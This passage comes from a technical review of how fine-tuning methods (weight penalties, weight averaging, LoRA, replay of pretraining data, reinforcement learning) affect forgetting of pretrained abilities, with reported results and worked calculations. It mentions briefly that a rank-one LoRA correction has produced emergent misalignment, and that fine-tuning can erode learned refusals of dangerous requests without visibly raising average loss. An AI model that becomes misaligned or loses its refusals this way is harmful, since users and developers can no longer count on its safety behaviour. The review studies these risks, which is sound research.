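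FRR-FT did best throughout, but its developers ran the comparison. Part of its advantage also comes from a loss term that trains the model to give the same prediction for an image and its distorted copy, rather than from staying close to CLIP. On ViT-B/32, that term alone raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.2% to 78.6% and accuracy under distribution shift from 45.4% to 48.5%.

The table also leaves out WiSE-FT. Wortsman and colleagues published scores for ViT-B/16, and their zero-shot model averages 59.4% on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A, the same as Yuan and colleagues'. Averaging with α = 0.5 gives 81.7% on ImageNet and 64.4% on those four sets, where no penalty in the table scores as high. With α = 0.65, it gives 82.6% and 62.8%, both slightly below FRR-FT. These are separate training runs, so small differences mean little, but the older penalties all do worse than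 averaging can.

Averaging has had mixed results outside image classification. It did worse than a loss term protecting old skills in the 2026 video-search work, but better than weight penalties in Lin and colleagues' RLHF tests.

### When the new task needs large changes

A penalty for moving away from the pretrained model limits necessary changes as well as harmful ones. In Yuan and colleagues' runs, L2-SP cut the ResNet-50 model's ImageNet accuracy from 76.2% to 64.4% and raised its accuracy on shifted data by less than a percentage point.

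Tian and colleagues saw a similar loss on Quickdraw, the DomainNet style that CLIP's pretraining seems to have covered least. Full fine-tuning reached 68.7% on new Quickdraw images and L2-SP only 62.2%, while accuracy on the other styles stayed below 6% for both. SPD lost less accuracy on Quickdraw, scoring 66.8%, and raised accuracy on the other styles to 16.7%.

Keeping weights near their starting values helps only if all of those values are worth keeping. In the clip-art experiment, the strongest L2-SP penalty kept the weights almost at their starting values, and accuracy was 27% on clip art and 15% on other styles. Zero-shot CLIP does far better than that on DomainNet, so the penalty was probably also preventing an untrained head from learning.

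A penalty for moving away from the pretrained model can help even when that model does badly on the new task. In Yuan and colleagues' tests on wildlife photographs from new locations, zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 15% and full fine-tuning 64%, while fine-tuning with a penalty scored 68% (L2-SP), 74% (LDIFS) and 78% (FRR-FT). CLIP's features were evidently worth preserving even though its answers were mostly wrong. But the penalties raised accuracy at familiar locations by similar amounts, so they may mainly have reduced overfitting.

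Averaging can give lower accuracy than a penalty when the model has a lot to learn. Tian and colleagues used LoRA to train PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about images. Its accuracy rose from 54.4% to 86.3% with ordinary training and to 87.4% with the SPD penalty, but averaging with WiSE-FT lowered it to 71.4%.

The KL penalty in RLHF also makes it hard to teach behavior that the reference model rarely shows. Suppose the reference model refuses a dangerous request one time in a thousand. With the same reward and β = 0.455 as before, the odds of refusing rise ninefold, but the best policy under the penalty still refuses less than 1% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning before RLHF helps, because developers can first teach the model to refuse such requests and then use that model as the reference.

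## Does training fewer parameters preserve more?

A penalty discourages pretrained weights from changing, while parameter-efficient fine-tuning freezes most or all of them and trains a small number of other parameters. Developers use parameter-efficient fine-tuning mainly to save memory, but researchers also expected it to preserve more of what a model learned in pretraining. Linear probing is the extreme case, since it trains only the head.

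### What the methods train

The most widely used method is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It keeps a pretrained weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has m rows and n columns, B is m × r and A is r × n. The rank r is usually between 8 and 64, and the constant α scales the correction. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the pretrained one.

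In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a typical weight matrix is 4,096 by 4,096. Full fine-tuning trains all 16,777,216 of its entries. At rank 16, LoRA trains a 4,096 × 16 matrix B and a 16 × 4,096 matrix A, which together have 131,072 entries, or 0.78% as many.

Adapters are small new networks inserted between the pretrained model's frozen layers. Prefix tuning freezes all the model's weights and adds trainable vectors at each layer, which the model processes as if they came from extra words before the input. Prompt tuning adds such vectors only at the first layer, which amounts to searching for the best prompt without limiting it to real words.

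### Why frozen weights don't guarantee unchanged behavior

The model computes with W′ rather than W, so the layer's output for an input x changes by (α/r)BAx. This change is certain to be zero only if x is at right angles to every row of A. The rank limits how many directions can change, but not the size of the change. A rank-one correction could multiply the response to one feature by a hundred, and if most inputs contain that feature, most outputs will change. Researchers have produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-one correction. Prefixes and prompts can also have wide effects, just as an ordinary written instruction can change all of a model's answers.

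Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, studied this in a toy model of attention, the mechanism a language model uses to relate words to one another. Their analysis suggests that forgetting sets in sharply once the correction exceeds a certain size or the network exceeds a certain depth. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) improved the balance between old and new skills by adding a penalty to LoRA, so ordinary LoRA evidently still causes some forgetting.

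Freezing the original weights does guarantee that developers can recover the original model by removing the correction. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, points out that one server can store the original weights once and run many LoRA corrections on top of them.

### Evidence that LoRA forgets less

The 2021 papers that introduced prefix tuning and prompt tuning reported that these methods transferred better to unfamiliar topics or domains than full fine-tuning did. *Fine-Tuning without Distortion*, a 2022 workshop abstract, gives a reason: tuning only prefixes, a linear probe or the layer that encodes input words can preserve pretrained information that full fine-tuning distorts. Tomihari and Sato's results with review classifiers fit this account, since LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning on familiar reviews but better on the shifted sets.

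Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known study of forgetting, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained Llama-2-7B, an open language model, on code and on mathematics. For each subject, they tried continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and fine-tuning on about 100,000 or more question-answer pairs. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256, using the best learning rate they found for each method. To measure forgetting, they averaged scores on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and science.

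| Score (%) | New task, full | New task, LoRA | General tests, full | General tests, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 26.3 | 22.4 | 54.5 | 61.7 |
| Code, questions and answers | 49.7 | 49.8 | 41.4 | 50.9 |
| Math, continued pretraining | 29.3 | 20.3 | 61.3 | 61.6 |
| Math, questions and answers | 64.2 | 63.4 | 55.9 | 56.7 |

The LoRA scores are for rank 256, except the 50.9, which is for rank 64. The new-task scores are each method's best, and the general scores don't always come from the same point in training.

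LoRA preserved much more than full fine-tuning after training on code, but barely more after training on math. Lower ranks learned less, with rank 16 scoring 35.8% after four passes through the coding questions and rank 64 scoring 41.7%. LoRA also forgot less than full fine-tuning with weight decay or dropout, two standard ways of limiting overfitting. Its solutions to programming problems were also more varied.

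### Comparing models that learned equally well

A model can forget less simply by learning less, so a fair comparison of forgetting needs models that have learned the new task equally well. Suppose full fine-tuning gains 10 points on a new task and loses 6 elsewhere, while LoRA gains 7 and loses 3. A fair test would rerun full fine-tuning with a lower learning rate or fewer steps, so that it also gains 7 points. If it then loses 5 points elsewhere, LoRA preserves more. If it loses only 3, LoRA preserves no more than the gentler full fine-tuning does.

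Biderman and colleagues plotted forgetting against learning for runs of different lengths. Rank-256 LoRA reached the same score as full fine-tuning on the coding questions and forgot less, but full fine-tuning had a slightly better trade-off on the math questions. The researchers found the patterns too varied to conclude that the two methods differ fundamentally.

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) trained RoBERTa on six classification tasks with LoRA and with full fine-tuning until both methods were equally accurate. LoRA still lost less of the model's ability to predict its pretraining text, so its advantage didn't come from learning less of the new tasks. But at high learning rates, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning, though its accuracy on the new task was nearly the same. Fixing LoRA's scaling factor α at 8 instead of setting it to twice the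 rank also increased forgetting without affecting that accuracy.

Training on several tasks in sequence gave the opposite result. After each of six tasks, Shuttleworth and colleagues merged the LoRA correction into the weights and started a new one. LoRA lost its earlier skills much faster than full fine-tuning, and the lowest ranks did worst. A similar experiment with another small language model, BERT, seems to contradict this. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports average forgetting of 19.9% for full fine-tuning and 0.6% for LoRA. But final accuracy across the tasks averaged 64.5% for full fine-tuning and 59.5% for LoRA. LoRA forgot almost nothing and still finished lower, so it must have learned the tasks less well.

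### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth and colleagues examined the weights to find out why models fine-tuned with LoRA forget. Any weight matrix is a sum of terms σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, where the directions uᵢ and vᵢ are called singular vectors and the scaling factor σᵢ is called a singular value. Each term takes the input's component along vᵢ, scales it by σᵢ, and outputs the result along uᵢ.

An intruder dimension is a singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix whose cosine similarity to every pretrained singular vector is below a chosen threshold. A similarity of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. Such a vector can exist even though the pretrained vectors span the whole space. In 4,096 dimensions, for example, a vector made of equal parts of all the pretrained vectors has a similarity of only 1/64 to each.

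LoRA models had many intruders among the ten singular vectors with the largest singular values in each matrix, while fully fine-tuned models had almost none. Across RoBERTa runs with different learning rates, the number of intruders correlated strongly with forgetting (rank correlation 0.97) but had no clear relation to accuracy on the new task.

To test whether intruders cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced the singular value of the top intruder in each matrix. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics, cutting it to 30% removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Shrinking pretrained singular vectors of similar size made forgetting worse. This is good evidence that intruders cause some of LoRA's forgetting. But they can't explain why full fine-tuning causes more forgetting than LoRA after a single task, because full fine-tuning produces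 almost no intruders.

### How much depends on the learning rate

Full fine-tuning can cause much less forgetting at a lower learning rate. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four language models with about a billion parameters each and compared runs that had reached the same training loss. Higher learning rates left the models worse at general tasks and changed their features more. In single training steps on one of the models, they found that doubling the step size roughly doubles the change in features but less than doubles the reduction in loss. Reaching a given loss in large steps therefore changes the features more. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that lower learning rates also reduced forgetting in tiny models that learned English and then Spanish, though the benefit of lowering the rate further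 shrank as the rate fell.

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) taught a 7-billion-parameter model to use software tools. Using a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered its score on the new task by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points on older ones. They did not test LoRA.

In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) present the strongest challenge to LoRA's reputation. They pretrained GPT-2, a small language model, then fine-tuned it on mathematics, instructions and code. For each method, they tried a range of learning rates and saved models throughout training. For every LoRA model, they found a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. Higher LoRA ranks generally gave better trade-offs than lower ones. Full fine-tuning also beat LoRA when they trained Llama-2-7B on mathematics.

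This result holds only if full fine-tuning uses the same optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) as pretraining. By comparing the methods only at the learning rate where each learned most, Liu and colleagues could reproduce the earlier finding that LoRA learns less and forgets less. Biderman and colleagues had also tuned learning rates, but only to maximize learning. Their math results already slightly favored full fine-tuning, so the Llama-2-7B test doesn't directly challenge their finding that LoRA did better on code.

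LoRA doesn't always learn less than full fine-tuning. Earlier evidence was mixed. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports that LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on GPT-3 but averaged 1.96 points lower across more than 100 tasks on a smaller model. Thinking Machines tried ranks from 1 to 512 and found that LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, provided it is applied to all the layers, not only the attention layers, and uses a learning rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning. LoRA falls behind when the dataset is too large for its correction to the weights to capture, as in Biderman and colleagues' continued pretraining.

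In reinforcement learning, even a rank-one correction was enough. Thinking Machines estimates that each attempt at a problem supplies about one bit of information, so 32 attempts at each of 10,000 problems supply about 320,000 bits. A rank-one correction to an 8-billion-parameter model has about 3 million parameters.

### Differences among parameter-efficient methods

*PEFT-Arena* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared many parameter-efficient methods on the same tasks, including orthogonal fine-tuning, which multiplies W by a trainable rotation instead of adding a correction. A larger block size gives the rotation more parameters. These are some of the results for Qwen2.5-7B trained on mathematics.

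| Change in score (points) | Mathematics | General tests |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | +15.3 | −12.7 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | +7.2 | −7.8 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | +9.6 | −12.1 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | +10.1 | −8.8 |
| Orthogonal, block size 32 | +11.6 | −2.6 |
| Orthogonal, block size 64 | +10.9 | −11.0 |

Rank-16 LoRA learned much less than full fine-tuning and forgot almost as much. Huang and colleagues conclude that orthogonal fine-tuning offers the best balance. But doubling its block size raised forgetting from 2.6 points to 11.0 without improving mathematics, while doubling LoRA's rank from 16 to 32 reduced forgetting. Changes like these suggest that chance plays a large part in the results.

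Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, point out that this comparison used one learning rate for all the parameter-efficient methods and ran each once. They tuned the learning rate separately for six such methods, including orthogonal fine-tuning, and ran each three times. LoRA limited forgetting most consistently while staying competitive on the new tasks, but they did not test full fine-tuning. They also reviewed 64 papers that proposed parameter-efficient methods. Only seven clearly used separate validation data to choose among at least three learning rates for both the new method and its main rival.

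Liu and colleagues found that LoRA generally causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning when each method uses the settings that work best for the new task. A developer who tests only the new task will therefore probably preserve more of the model's earlier abilities with LoRA. A developer who also measures forgetting may do as well or better by using full fine-tuning with a lower learning rate, but this requires more memory and a set of tests for the abilities worth keeping.

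## What does mixing in pretraining data or the pretraining objective add?

Low learning rates, penalties and low-rank corrections all limit how much fine-tuning changes a model. Developers can also make fine-tuning more like pretraining, either by applying the pretraining objective to the new data or by continuing to train on some of the pretraining data (replay).

### Fine-tuning CLIP with its original loss

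Ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP drops the loss that CLIP was built on. It trains the image network to pick the right category from a fixed list and usually leaves the text network alone. Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Finetune like you pretrain*, kept the original loss. Their method, FLYP, turns each label into a caption, such as "a photo of a lemon", and continues CLIP's pretraining on the resulting pairs. If sᵢⱼ is the similarity between image i and caption j in a batch, the loss for pair i is

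−ln[exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ)] − ln[exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ)].

The first term is small when image i matches its own caption better than it matches the other captions in the batch, and the second is small when caption i matches its own image better than it matches the other images. Fine-tuning updates both networks, and the finished model classifies images the same way zero-shot CLIP does.

These are the results for a mid-sized CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet, before and after averaging its weights with the zero-shot model's.

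| Accuracy (%) | ImageNet | Five shifted sets | ImageNet, averaged | Five shifted sets, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 58.7 | | |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.4 | 54.8 | 82.5 | 61.3 |
| L2-SP | 81.6 | 57.9 | 82.2 | 58.9 |
| LP-FT | 81.8 | 60.5 | 82.1 | 61.8 |
| FLYP | 82.6 | 60.2 | 82.9 | 63.2 |

FLYP clearly beat full fine-tuning on shifted data, but it beat LP-FT there only after averaging. Roughly the same pattern held across all seven shifted datasets that Goyal and colleagues tried. They chose the mixing coefficient by ImageNet accuracy, so the averaged models could probably have done better on shifted data. FLYP helped more when labels were scarce. With 32 examples per category, it reached 68.0% on classifying the sentiment of text shown as an image, compared with 63.6% for LP-FT.

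It isn't clear why FLYP works. Training both networks with the ordinary classification loss did worse, and so did using the contrastive loss with the text network frozen. The number of caption templates made no difference. When a batch contains two lemon photographs with the same caption, the loss counts each photograph's copy of the caption as wrong for the other, so the first fraction can never exceed one half. Oddly, accuracy fell by 1.3 points when Goyal and colleagues removed the terms responsible for this apparent flaw in a two-category task. They conclude that an exact match with pretraining matters but don't explain why. *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, a 2026 paper with almost the same title, uses the idea to make such models harder to fool with altered images.

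Evidence from language models suggests that matching the pretraining objective is not enough to prevent forgetting. Supervised fine-tuning already uses that objective, since it trains the model to predict the next token of an example answer, but language models still forget. For them, then, the data matter more than the form of the loss.

### Replay as a penalty on pretraining inputs

Suppose each training example comes from the pretraining data with probability p and from the new task's data otherwise. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, write the resulting loss as

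L_mix = (1 − p)·L_ft + p·L_pt,

where L_ft is the average loss on the new data and L_pt is the average loss on the pretraining data. Dividing by 1 − p gives L_ft + λL_pt, with λ = p/(1 − p). So replay has the same form as the penalties for moving away from the pretrained model. With 1% replay, λ is about 0.01.

LDIFS and the KL penalty in RLHF compare the new model with the old one on the new task's images or prompts, so they can miss changes on other inputs. Replay measures the loss on pretraining inputs. In the two-dimensional example of feature distortion, replaying (0, 1) with its correct output would have exposed the error that full fine-tuning made there. For a language model, the pretraining text already contains the correct output, which is the next token.

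Replay also penalizes divergence, but in the opposite direction from the usual RLHF penalty. The average of −ln p(x) over texts x drawn from a distribution q equals KL(q‖p) plus a constant, so if the pretrained model matches its training text well, replay approximately penalizes the divergence of the pretrained model from the new one. In the earlier example, where a model keeps only one of two equally likely answers, the RLHF penalty was only 0.69, but the divergence in the other direction is infinite. Replay thus discourages a model from dropping things it used to write, at least on the kinds of text replayed.

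### InstructGPT

OpenAI's InstructGPT was the first well-known use of replay in alignment training. As *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports, RLHF with an algorithm called PPO made the model worse on several public tests of language ability, so OpenAI added a pretraining term and called the new version PPO-ptx. It maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π_SFT) + γ·E[ln π(x_pre)].

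The first two terms are the usual RLHF objective, with the supervised fine-tuned model, π_SFT, as the reference. In the third term, x_pre is text from the pretraining data and γ sets the strength of replay. Setting γ to zero gives ordinary PPO.

The pretraining term reduced the performance losses on every dataset tested. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, PPO-ptx even beat GPT-3. It still trailed GPT-3 on translation and on two reading tests, DROP and SQuADv2. Human raters liked PPO-ptx's answers about as much as those of the version without replay, so adding the term did little harm to performance on the intended task.

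OpenAI found a value of the pretraining coefficient γ that reversed the losses on DROP and SQuADv2 while barely reducing the reward. Raising the KL coefficient β instead reduced the reward a lot and never fully restored the two scores. Measuring the divergence from GPT-3 rather than π_SFT gave similar results, so the choice of reference model wasn't the main problem. The pretraining term probably worked better because it covered a much wider range of text than the KL penalty, which applied only to answers to customers' prompts. In Lin and colleagues' RLHF experiments, however, averaging weights mostly did better than replay.

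### How much replay is enough

Bethune and colleagues measured how forgetting depends on the share of pretraining data mixed into fine-tuning. They pretrained five language models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on 12 kinds of text, including emails, code, mathematics and legal opinions. Across 1,500 runs, they used between 300,000 and 30 million tokens of new text and mixed in 0%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% or 5% pretraining data. For each run, they took the model with the lowest validation loss on the new text and measured its loss on pretraining text.

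This formula fitted the results:

L_pt = L⁰_pt + A·D^β / ((1 + Bp)N)^α + E

L⁰_pt is the pretraining loss before fine-tuning, D is the number of new tokens and N is the number of parameters. The constants A, B, E, α and β differ for each kind of text. Forgetting grows with D because a model can train longer on a large dataset before it overfits, and so drifts further. Forgetting shrinks as N grows. Replay acts like extra parameters. With B = 9,135, the fitted value for mathematics, replaying 1% has the same effect in the formula as making the model 92 times larger.

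The fitted constants give these approximate increases in pretraining loss for the smallest model after training on 30 million tokens.

| Share of replayed data | Mathematics | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.82 | 0.17 |
| 0.1% | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| 1% | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 5% | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Replay helps most with mathematics, which is least like the pretraining text. Wikipedia articles resemble web text, so training on them does less damage even without replay. The increase never reaches zero because of E, which is about 0.05 or 0.06. Bethune and colleagues attribute this remainder to the learning rate. Pretraining ended with a very low rate, and fine-tuning at a higher one undoes some of the improvement from that last stage, even on pure pretraining data.

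The formula predicts the total pretraining loss with an average error of 0.49%. The error is proportionally larger for the increase alone, which is usually a small part of the total. When Bethune and colleagues fitted the formula only to models of up to 334 million parameters and datasets of up to 3 million tokens, its average error on larger models and datasets was 0.83%.

One percent can be very little text. In one run with the smallest model, fine-tuning reached its best point after about 1,800 steps, after training on only about 600,000 replayed tokens. The replayed text still needs variety, because when Bethune and colleagues reused a small set of pretraining text during a long run, the model overfitted to that text too, and forgetting increased.

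### Spare capacity and learning rates

Small models may forget more because they have no spare capacity for new information. *Forgetting in Language Models* tested this by training models with 6 million parameters on English and then on Spanish, with a penalty on changes to their predictions for English text. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English. A model pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. Replay can train a model on what it is losing, but it can't increase the model's capacity. Across models of different sizes, though, adding replay reduced forgetting much more than adding parameters did.

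Replay also changes which learning rate is best. Low learning rates limit forgetting but need many more training steps. With replay mixed into each batch, the small models could use a high learning rate and reach the same loss on Spanish much sooner, while avoiding most of the forgetting that high rates otherwise cause. Among models with the same English loss after pretraining, those pretrained at a higher learning rate forgot less later.

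### Why replay can help with the new task

Bethune and colleagues found that replay hardly affected the loss on the new text, and sometimes lowered it when that text was scarce, even though replay takes up training steps that could go to new data. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, studied this benefit directly. They trained models with 150 million parameters on 4 billion tokens in total, of which 4 million came from the target task and the rest from ordinary web text. In the runs with replay, they moved some of the web text from pretraining into fine-tuning, so the total amount of training stayed the same.

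The gains are reported as data efficiency. A value of 2 means that training without replay would need twice as much target data to reach the same loss on the target task.

| Data efficiency | Instructions (Flan) | Mathematics (FineMath) | Code (StarCoder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay in fine-tuning | 1.87 | 1.49 | 1.09 |
| Replay in mid-training | 2.06 | 1.85 | 1.53 |
| Mid-training, some target data moved earlier | 4.80 | 2.49 | 1.53 |

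In mid-training, the target data arrive near the end of pretraining, under one continuous learning-rate schedule. The baseline for the last two rows is mid-training without replay, which was already 2.8 to 9.9 times as data-efficient as ordinary fine-tuning. Kotha and Liang used replay shares from 25% to 87.5%, far more than Bethune and colleagues did. A 1% share may be enough to protect old abilities, but improving a new one seems to take more.

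They suggest two reasons for the gain. The first is that the training loss jumps when the data change suddenly, and replay makes the change less abrupt and gives the model more steps to recover. They have not established how much damage the jump does.

The other reason is that replay can reduce overfitting. Suppose a certain weight should be 1.0 for web text and 1.2 for the new task, but the only example of the new task is noisy and is best fit by 2.0. Training on that example alone gives an error of 0.8. Averaging it equally with a replayed example that is best fit by 1.0 gives a weight of 1.5, which reduces the error to 0.3. With thousands of new examples, the noise would average out, and training on them alone would give almost exactly 1.2. Equal replay would then pull the weight to 1.1 and increase the error to about 0.1. Kotha and Liang saw this pattern in a simulated regression with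 400 dimensions, where replay helped only when examples of the new task were fairly scarce. A well-chosen penalty on the size of the weight changes worked even better in the simulation, but weight decay, the closest standard equivalent for language models, helped less than replay.

Replay also improved two models with 8 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct learned to navigate websites from a limited set of demonstrations, and mixing in general instructions raised its accuracy by up to 4.5 points from 32.9%. The base version trained on 200 million tokens of Basque, and replaying web text raised its accuracy on common-sense questions in Basque by up to 2 points. In both cases, replay added training steps. If replayed data makes up a share ρ of the training mix and all the new data is kept, training takes 1/(1 − ρ) times as many steps, or twice as many when ρ is 50%.

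### Replay is not a substitute for early exposure

Replay mixes old data into the new stage of training, but developers who control pretraining can also mix some of the new data into pretraining. In Kotha and Liang's experiments, this more than doubled data efficiency for instructions compared with replay alone, but added nothing for code. When three quarters of the new data had appeared in pretraining, replay stopped helping and sometimes did harm.

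Larger models can show the same effect. In one comparison, two models with a billion parameters are fine-tuned on the same music, the first after pretraining on web text alone and the second after pretraining on web text with a small share of symbolic music. Replaying 10% or 20% web text slows overfitting in the first model, but the second reaches a lower loss on new music even without replay. The second also forgets less during fine-tuning, because it has less left to learn. However, repeating a very small dataset throughout a long pretraining run causes overfitting before fine-tuning begins.

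This advice is of little use to most developers who fine-tune an open model, because they can't change its pretraining and often don't have its pretraining data.

### When the pretraining data are unavailable

A simple solution is to use similar public data, as Kotha and Liang did for Llama. A language model can also produce its own replay data, since pretraining taught it to generate text like its training text. *Forgetting in Language Models* describes a version that needs no stored examples, in which the developer freezes a copy of the model before fine-tuning, samples text from it, and mixes that text into training. In a small demonstration, a model with 2 million parameters learned to add numbers, reverse digits, sort digits and add modulo 1,000, one task after another. The model lost each earlier skill under ordinary training but kept them all when training included samples from the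 frozen copy.

The developer can train the new model to predict each next token of the replayed text as usual, or penalize the KL divergence between the frozen model's next-token probabilities and the new model's. On text sampled from the frozen model, both methods push the weights in the same direction on average. The KL penalty is less noisy because it compares the probabilities of all possible tokens instead of using only the one sampled.

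The difference is larger with substitute data. When Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct learned to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, its accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge fell. The KL penalty prevented almost all of this loss, whether it was computed on the model's own samples or on public data from another model's pretraining. Ordinary next-token training on the public data caused more forgetting than no replay at all, probably because it taught the model another new distribution, while the KL penalty only required the model's predictions on that text to stay the same.

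Instruction-tuned models normally respond to a request, but to sample from this one, the researchers gave it only the marker that opens a document. It produced text like its pretraining data, including the beginning of a medical paper, a passage about Cinderella and some Python code. This was the paper's only experiment with a model of a billion parameters or more, and most of the others used models with at most 46 million.

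### What a low pretraining loss can hide

Most of these experiments measure forgetting by average loss or test scores, which are not sensitive to changes in a model's dispositions, such as whether it refuses dangerous requests. Suppose that at one in 100,000 tokens of pretraining text, the model could continue either safely or unsafely, and fine-tuning cuts the probability of a safe continuation from 99% to 1%. If the text itself continues safely 99% of the time at those points, the average loss rises by about 0.00005, around a thousandth of the 0.05 increase that Bethune and colleagues' formula predicts even with generous replay. A run that replays 600,000 tokens would include about six such points, which might be too few to prevent the change.

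Replaying web text can preserve a model's knowledge of French or chemistry, but web text contains few examples of how developers want an assistant to behave. The samples from Llama's instruction-tuned model were documents rather than conversations, so the Verilog experiment doesn't show whether the model still answered users the way it had before. To preserve behavior learned in alignment training, developers would probably have to replay examples of that behavior, as they do when they mix safety data into later training.

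InstructGPT often followed instructions in French and answered questions about code, although more than 96% of its fine-tuning data was in English and little of it concerned code. These are selected examples, and OpenAI does not compare them with PPO without replay, so they don't show whether the pretraining term helped. On a test of truthfulness, the PPO models generally did better than GPT-3, except that the smallest model with replay did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

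## Why does reinforcement learning forget less than supervised fine-tuning?

Replay protects only what the replayed data cover, so developers have to decide in advance what is worth keeping. Reinforcement learning (RL) seems to preserve much of a model's earlier ability without any old data. A model that learns a task through RL usually forgets less than one that learns it equally well through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). RL can still cause some forgetting, as when InstructGPT's scores on several public tests fell during RLHF.

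### Matching the two methods on the new task

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. For the language model they used GRPO, an RL algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt, then makes the above-average ones more likely and the others less likely. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no KL penalty. SFT used the same prompts, and for mathematics and chemistry the example answers came from larger models. They measured forgetting with six general tests for the language model and drawer-opening tasks for the robot.

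They trained dozens of models with different settings, kept those within two points of each method's best trade-offs between new and old tasks, and compared the resulting curves. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on the old tasks hardly changed under RL but fell under SFT. The drop was sharpest in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with large losses on the old ones. SFT on chemistry showed the same trade-off in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

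### Forgetting and KL divergence

Shenfeld and colleagues needed hundreds of runs to find out what predicts forgetting, so they built a toy version of the problem. They pretrained a small network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone. The network had to name any even digit when shown an even one, and any odd digit when shown an odd one. For a picture of a 4, both "0" and "8" were correct, so the network could reach perfect accuracy in many different ways.

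Accuracy loss on clothing followed a single curve when plotted against KL(base‖tuned), the divergence of the base model from the fine-tuned one, measured on the digits. A quadratic fit explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), while measures of weight change explained only 34% to 58%. In the language models, the fit with KL was looser, with an R² of 0.71.

An invented example shows why RL might produce a smaller divergence. Suppose a base model answers a question wrongly with probability 0.6 and gives two right answers, A and B, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. These are three ways to be always right:

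| | Probability of A | Probability of B | KL(tuned‖base), in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the ratio of A to B | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Always B | 0 | 1 | 2.30 |

(A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural.) Among policies that never answer wrongly, the first is the closest to the base model. SFT on a dataset that always gives B leads to the last policy.

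RL is on-policy, meaning it trains on answers sampled from the model itself. Ten samples from the base model would contain about six wrong answers, three A's and one B. Discarding the wrong answers leaves A and B in their original ratio, so training pushes the model toward the first policy. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that this filtering always gives the closest fully correct distribution. They also proved that, under certain conditions, repeated training converges to the closest fully correct policy the model can represent.

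Neural networks don't generally meet those conditions. If the model in the example had a separate adjustable score for each answer, ordinary gradient steps would at first raise A's score three times as fast as B's, because the model samples A three times as often. Over a long run, A would take nearly all the probability and the model would lose variety. The divergence would approach 1.20, still much less than 2.30.

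The theory explains a slightly different quantity from the one that best predicted forgetting in the experiments. The theorem and the table use KL(tuned‖base), often called reverse KL, which averages over the tuned model's answers. The best predictor was the forward KL, KL(base‖tuned), which averages over the base model's answers. In the example, forward KL is infinite for all three policies, because none of them ever gives the wrong answer that the base model gives 60% of the time. If every answer kept at least a 1% chance, forward KL would be about 2.09 for the policy that otherwise keeps the ratio and 3.25 for the one that nearly always gives B. The two directions agree on the ranking here, and in the toy network reverse KL predicted forgetting almost as well (R² of 0.93).

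### On-policy data or a small divergence?

RL also differs from SFT in learning from wrong answers. To test whether this or on-policy data explains why RL forgets less, Shenfeld and colleagues compared GRPO and SFT with two other methods on the chemistry task. One trained only on the model's own correct answers and preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO. The other learned from both correct and incorrect answers written by other models, and it forgot about as much as SFT. The reduced forgetting therefore came from on-policy data rather than from learning from wrong answers.

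Yet SFT could forget as little as RL, or less, when it had the right labels. In the toy network, SFT on labels drawn from the closest fully correct distribution forgot less than RL. SFT on labels from an RL-trained network forgot about as much as RL.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison on four Llama and Qwen models. The researchers trained each model on one task and tested it on the other tasks, a mathematics test and two safety tests. These are the results for the two larger models.

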